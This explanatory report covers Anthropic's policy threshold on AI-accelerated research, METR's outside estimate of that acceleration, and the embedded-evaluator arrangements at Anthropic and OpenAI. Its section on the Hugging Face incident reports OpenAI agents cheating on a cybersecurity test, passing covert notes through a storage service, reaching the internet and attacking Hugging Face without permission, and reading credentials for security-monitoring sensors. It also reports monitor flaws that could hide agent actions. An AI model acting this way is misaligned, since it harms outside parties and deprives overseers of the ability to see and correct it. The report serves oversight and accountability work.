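- **November 2.** It admitted that this had already happened in the past. It also disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.
- **November 10.** It reported that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The basis was its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

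The day before the last filing, Anthropic had published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's direction rather than a single model. METR, which had seen unpublished company data, considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15.

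Anthropic has a good reason to take forecasts into account. Benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is complete, so a company that waited for the scores would make its safety decision too late. But a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Investors got the determination first, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. As of November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post from a week earlier in which McCandlish promised that a fuller report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, with new safety and security measures, would follow in the coming weeks.

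### What the policy requires once the threshold is met

Anthropic does not have to pause. It has instead promised the following measures:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
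- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and tendencies, including attempts to fool the company's own auditing methods
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such discoveries
- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should argue convincingly that neither attackers backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and treat its evidence with suspicion, because AI systems may have produced or manipulated much of it. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets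 this standard, but it can continue even if it falls short.

The policy requires Anthropic to delay if it has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern makes clear evidence about competitors difficult to obtain. The duty also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

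If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it has done so. In both cases Anthropic judges the evidence about its competitors, often with little information. A company could sincerely conclude that neither case applies and carry on.

The November determination also leaves unclear whether outside review is compulsory yet. Review is required when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic based its determination on models it expects to build and did not identify an existing model that crosses the threshold, so it could conclude that the requirement does not yet apply. The practical difference may be small, because Anthropic's separate plan for the threshold includes outside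 review anyway and METR had already reviewed part of the August report.

Anthropic may soon change the rules again. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, the company is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. It does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new generations without meaningful human oversight. On November 30, Amodei announced a delay to a training run and a 14-day wait before new models may help build later ones, neither of which version 3.4 required.

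### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it sustains a pace for several months at which generational improvements take a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling gives an earlier warning than this fivefold speed-up, though the two companies measure progress differently. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

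The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly distinguishes AI that substantially accelerates progress from AI that can automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. Internal governance bodies oversee the response. None of the three companies gives an outside body the power to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

### The argument over self-set limits

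People inside an AI company know far more about its systems than anyone else. McCandlish makes this point about the speed of progress, which outsiders struggle to judge because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. A company can also correct a bad rule quickly. Anthropic fixed the ambiguous wording of version 3.0 within six weeks, after readers pointed it out.

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks, and Mowshowitz largely agrees. California and New York later wrote the idea into law.

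Anthropic's main argument against its old pledge is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

This argument depends on how much a pause by one company would raise the risk from the others. Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each create an independent 2% risk of catastrophe per year. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. For the pause to make things worse, the risk from each remaining company would have to rise above about 2.7%, an increase of a third. That could happen if the others relied heavily on the pausing company's safety research or sped up to take its customers.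 Anthropic gives reasons why a unilateral pause might backfire but does not estimate how large these effects would be.

Even some critics agree that the old pledge was unrealistic. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic should stop building stronger models, but he also calls the old policy unworkable and thinks it is right to abandon it. He still insists that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. GovAI also prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

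The case against self-set limits is that the company can amend a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. In a small example from 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. That reason was sensible, but an outside rule-maker might have kept the deadline and asked for more staff.

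The temptation grows with the money at stake. Observer reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. A long pause would put future revenue at risk, and Anthropic would still owe most of what it had committed. The chief executive, who has to weigh these costs, is also one of the two people who decide whether the risks are acceptable.

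Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company has kept its own rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the training run it postponed, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The developer believes Anthropic moved the date because it had also told investors about a delay. Securities law made the claim more credible, but it gave outsiders no say in how long the delay should last.

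Anthropic writes in the policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. These third parties would decide which companies have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether the company's own arguments are good enough.

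## An outside measurement of AI-driven research: METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's research threshold depends on how fast its models improve, and outsiders normally learn that rate only from the company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff used Anthropic's internal data to make their own estimate. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

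### What METR could see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) conducted its study at Anthropic's invitation. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to their models and to tokens, the units they use to measure usage. In August, METR announced that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months. It would therefore need Anthropic's permission, though not its money, to do another study of this kind.

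METR called its access unprecedented. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them
- records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, both in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) and in reinforcement learning
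- figures for training compute, the computing power that goes into training
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys of staff, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff

The interviews covered a wide range of topics that the parties had set in advance, but excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic also withheld relevant data in a few cases because it considered the data too sensitive.

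Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff frequently, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR believes that nobody at Anthropic knows more than they do about measuring the speed-up. Their help probably saved METR from many misreadings. But METR and Anthropic therefore worked from the same records and partly the same analysis, so an error in those records could have misled both.

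### From an index to a speed-up

METR's main figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, which lets researchers compare models over several years even though the best models eventually reach the top of any single test.

Plotting each model's score against its date and fitting a line gives a slope, the number of points gained per year. The speed-up is the ratio of two slopes:

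speed-up = slope after October 2025 ÷ slope before October 2025

METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At that ratio, a hypothetical rise of 10 points a year would become 19 points a year. METR also made a broader estimate using all its evidence.

| What METR estimated | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
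| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Share of the current acceleration that comes from AI | About 80% | Very uncertain |

The range in the first row is a statistical interval, and it lies well above 1, which would mean no change. The second range is a judgement by METR's staff, who still disagreed. Most people who worked on the project now accept a figure of about two.

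METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result is somewhat more credible because it contradicts METR's expectations.

METR takes the 1.9 to mean that one year brings roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace. This assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of real improvement everywhere on the scale. If a rise from 170 to 175 takes less improvement than a rise from 130 to 135, the line will steepen even when the underlying pace is constant. METR also warns that the index could understate progress, since it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

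The position of the break also matters, because an analyst who chooses it after looking at the data will tend to find a sharper turn. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, has tested for acceleration with a method that reduces this problem. It fitted several kinds of curve to past data, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

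Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on its public index, dating a 90% increase in the pace of progress to April 2024. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that increase. If Anthropic's models followed the wider trend, the doubling since October 2025 started from an already fast pace.

METR's access to unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The newest, which METR calls Model 4, scored 178.6 on the AECI, against 174.5 for the public Claude Opus 5.5, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported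 in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026).

Anthropic had already published a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The outside study changed the published number only a little, but it gave the public a figure from someone other than the company.

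### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR, which had figures on computing power for many areas of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI companies train each generation of models with more compute, and that alone makes the models better, but steady growth in compute produces steady gains. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year and each tripling adds 5 points to the index. Compute then adds the same 5 points every year, so it could explain a rise in the total yearly gain from 10 points to 19 only if compute itself grew faster.

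The remaining explanations included more staff, better ideas from people and help from AI. METR thinks that non-AI causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Its 80% estimate is for October 2026.

The simplest way to read that estimate is that if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase and everything else supplied 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would then be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace, so its actual pace is about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its policy threshold, although one of the threshold's conditions is that progress be twice as fast as it would be without significant AI help. The uncertainty in both of METR's figures is large enough to cover the difference between 1.7 and 2.

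Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly used AI to speed up their own work, and that fully autonomous contributions were less important. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### Why METR distrusted the staff polls

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, The Indian Express reports. Users of the most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5.

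METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. People had put little effort into them, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments and training runs. If staff become 12 times as fast and the waiting stays the same, the whole process takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 54%, of the original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. Even an accurate answer of 12 could therefore be consistent with a company-wide doubling.

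METR had other reasons for caution. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group. METR suspects this was because they remembered its earlier findings that people's impressions of their productivity differed from the measured effect.

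Experiments have also had problems measuring how much AI helps software developers. METR (2026) forbade developers from using AI on some of their tasks, but the developers chose which tasks to submit, and one admitted to holding back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore probably missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most. This kind of experiment may understate the benefit of AI, which polls may exaggerate.

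Another estimate, by METR researcher Kwa (2026), starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code merged per day. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before and applied standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and the assumption about quality is a large one. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

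METR concluded that the interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. They are also consistent with quite different figures, so the public case relies more on the slope of the index.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. It was also free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

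Anthropic used its right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

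METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, but readers cannot check whether it is.

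Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who says he leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He thinks Anthropic made the right trade-off and says it is still weighing the pros and cons.

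His argument is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a much weaker one to keep them from a regulator or a second assessor who promises the same confidentiality. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A confidential second reading would show whether other experts draw the same conclusions from the hidden evidence, without publishing any of it.

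Anthropic's commercial interest in the result is mixed. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news that its research has doubled in speed, but the same news strengthens the case for slowing that research down. McCandlish says METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. METR's freedom to publish them was an important protection because Anthropic could withhold the evidence behind them.

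METR shared in the power to check but had none of the other three. It could not pause a training run or change the policy threshold. It measured the speed of research, not whether Anthropic had adequate safeguards, and it needed an invitation to do so. McCandlish describes resident evaluators as a separate commitment, and they are meant to have a more lasting presence.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

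METR also reviews what Anthropic writes about itself. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected in part to a survey of staff about their use of the model, citing the number of people surveyed, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

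METR also found that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could automate all of it. Six months later, METR reported that this was happening at Anthropic, where people still did the research and AI made them faster. A risk assessment limited to whether AI can replace researchers would miss this kind of acceleration.

The May review criticised Anthropic's reasoning, but its conclusion could still have been correct. METR's criticism of the next report was more serious. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other unpublished data. In a review published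 the same day as the acceleration study, it found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain its own estimates.

The understatement may not have been deliberate, since Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about the data and a company's estimate of its own speed can easily be too low when that speed is rising. But the error made the situation look less urgent, and only someone with access to unpublished data could have established it.

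The correction was also slow. METR's review appeared almost 12 weeks after Benzinga covered the risk report on August 14. At twice the old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 weeks as it once did in nearly six months. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

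### Objections to the estimate

METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, which it used as the baseline, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than the baseline, the speed-up on the index would fall from 1.9 times, nearly double, to about 1.5 times.

The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests scored mechanically as pass or fail leave out the messiness of real work. He relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. Naam says Anthropic has not released similarly detailed data, so he cannot show that METR's slope is wrong, but his evidence weakens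 the inference from better benchmark scores to better research in general. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less certain about broader ones.

The choice of tasks may be less of a problem for the narrower question of whether AI is helping to build AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's, but his best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks. He thinks these skills matter more for starting a feedback loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index most closely.

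Rising spending is harder to set aside. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running AI agents. If Anthropic runs ten times as many agents as a year ago, their work counts as a contribution from AI, but Anthropic has also paid for it. The acceleration would be real but would depend on a growing budget. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it received more detail and is not confident in this finding.

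Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who wrote *Iron Makes Iron*, does not count the speed-up as strong recursion, because people probably still specify the tasks. METR's interviews largely support his view of how the work is organised. The speed-up still poses a risk, because if research moves twice as fast, outside reviewers have half as long to respond to each advance, whether people or AI systems chose the experiments.

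Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The index cannot settle whether that is right, because a ratio of two slopes shows that progress sped up after October 2025 but not whether it will keep accelerating. Better scores on well-specified tasks also do not show that AI can choose a research direction.

### Repeating the study at another company

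A measurement at one company is weak evidence about the industry. Another assessor could repeat it at other companies, but some of the available measures would transfer better than others.

| Measure | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated benchmark scores for internal models | The slopes before and after a break | Favours tasks that are easy to grade |
| Computing power for training and experiments | A test of whether compute explains the change | Commercially sensitive |
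| Headcount, and spending on staff and on AI agents | A way to separate human from AI labour | Prices of AI work change quickly |
| How researchers divide their time | Which work people have handed to AI | Needs careful records from before the change |
| Merged code | A rough sign of how much AI is used | Companies count and write code differently |
| Staff polls | Early signs of change | Answers are poorly calibrated |

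The first three would be enough for a basic repeat. An assessor could calculate the speed-up, check it against computing power and then make a rough estimate of AI's share. Records of researchers' time would improve that estimate. Merged code and polls are useful for following one company over a few months but poor for comparing companies.

The companies could compare speed-ups without sharing an index, because dividing one slope by another cancels out the units. A speed-up of 1.9 on Anthropic's scale could be compared with a ratio from a different scale. The indexes would need similar kinds of tests, though, because scores may accelerate on coding tasks but not on mathematics.

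The assessor would also have to date all models in the same way. If a company usually releases models three months after training ends, dating older models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training would shift the newest points three months earlier and make the trend line artificially steep. Setting the dating rule and the comparison period before seeing the scores would prevent this and make it harder for either side to choose a flattering baseline.

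Epoch's public index allows a first comparison without anyone's permission, but it covers only released models. At Anthropic, including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The gap could be larger at a company that keeps its best models internal for longer. Data on compute, headcount and agent spending are also mostly internal. To repeat METR's study elsewhere, an assessor would therefore have to persuade another company to share its internal data.

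## Evaluators working inside the companies

A company can admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, instead of inviting METR for one study at a time. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it was Hugging Face that raised the alarm.

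### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Signs of trouble had appeared inside OpenAI two months before the attack:

- **May 12.** During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that stores software. This is the first entry in OpenAI's own timeline. More agents left notes, and the service became their message board.
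- **Late May.** An OpenAI team saw an agent use the board and reach the internet without permission, but did not understand what this implied.
- **Early July.** The agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. The internal investigation that followed showed that they had compromised it, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The leaders who handled this incident did not know about the message board.
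- **July 8 to 13.** The main attack took place and peaked from July 11, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
- **July 16.** Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. It did not know whose they were.
- **July 20.** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and only then did OpenAI realise that both companies were investigating the same incident, writes Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

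By then, Hugging Face had ended the attack without OpenAI's help, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

OpenAI therefore had part of the evidence about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. One team had seen the message board and other people had investigated the outage, but nobody connected the two in time. An evaluator free to read across teams might have done so, though some of OpenAI's own staff presumably had the same access and missed the connection.

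Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. If agents can tamper with a company's monitoring, an evaluator who relies on the same records, without separate ones such as Hugging Face had, may miss what the company misses.

### What outside researchers could examine afterwards

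OpenAI let three researchers study the agents' behaviour on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on August 26, 2026. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

OpenAI at first allowed the researchers two days. The work took six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps, according to Reuters. OpenAI also decided which period counted as the incident, and its choice excluded the warning signs from May. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13, when about 1,200 agents used the message board.

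The three had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The researchers stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about losing access.

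A longer exercise at OpenAI began on July 21. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several new weaknesses in three weeks, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

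During that exercise, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed.

### The September pledges

Most outside evaluators get much less than three weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

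On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI later said assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

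Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines.

A dispute about publication soon followed the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal would have company staff watch the evaluators at work, and another would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

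The fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information. But the secrets a company most wants to protect may also be the evidence an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic responded that the Reuters account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Evaluators in the July exercise did not have the right to disclose this.

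### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its terms on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The French technology outlet Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

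METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic excludes the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share these details when a question of risk justifies it. The team's six members must also keep their work confidential from colleagues, including METR researchers who have other projects with Anthropic.

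METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

Even a narrow category of withheld information can include the most important evidence. Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and these details are central to judging how fast AI is improving AI. As with the separate acceleration study, METR's right to object publicly lets readers know that information is missing, but they still can't assess it.

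Anthropic plans three levels of access for its evaluators:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. SecureBio is at the first, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review. New evaluators start with fewer rights so that Anthropic can see whether they are competent and keep secrets. This is a sensible precaution, but it means an evaluator has to satisfy the company it is examining before it can publish freely.

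In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes simulated attacks on Anthropic's models and tests of their alignment and safeguards. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and do not rely on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Faculty does not meet that standard.

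Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. If Faculty published a damaging report, its parent Accenture could therefore lose sales, as well as part of a larger programme in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The open letter opposed this kind of commercial tie, though the tie doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

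### What OpenAI and others have put in place

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
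- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
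- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

These are useful projects by capable organisations. But each has a fixed scope, and Mowshowitz points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors also have no access to the company's internal chat. He concludes that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised in September but could be a good first step.

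Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the limits the article lists come from the published terms. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad misalignment survey METR had proposed.

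Apollo does have some protection. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in February and March in which Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Both companies also signed the White House accord, as did xAI.

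These evaluators have widely varying access, but under the published terms none of them can stop a training run or a release. At most they can publish a warning and leave customers, investors or politicians to pressure the company.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with outside assessors, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ, two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

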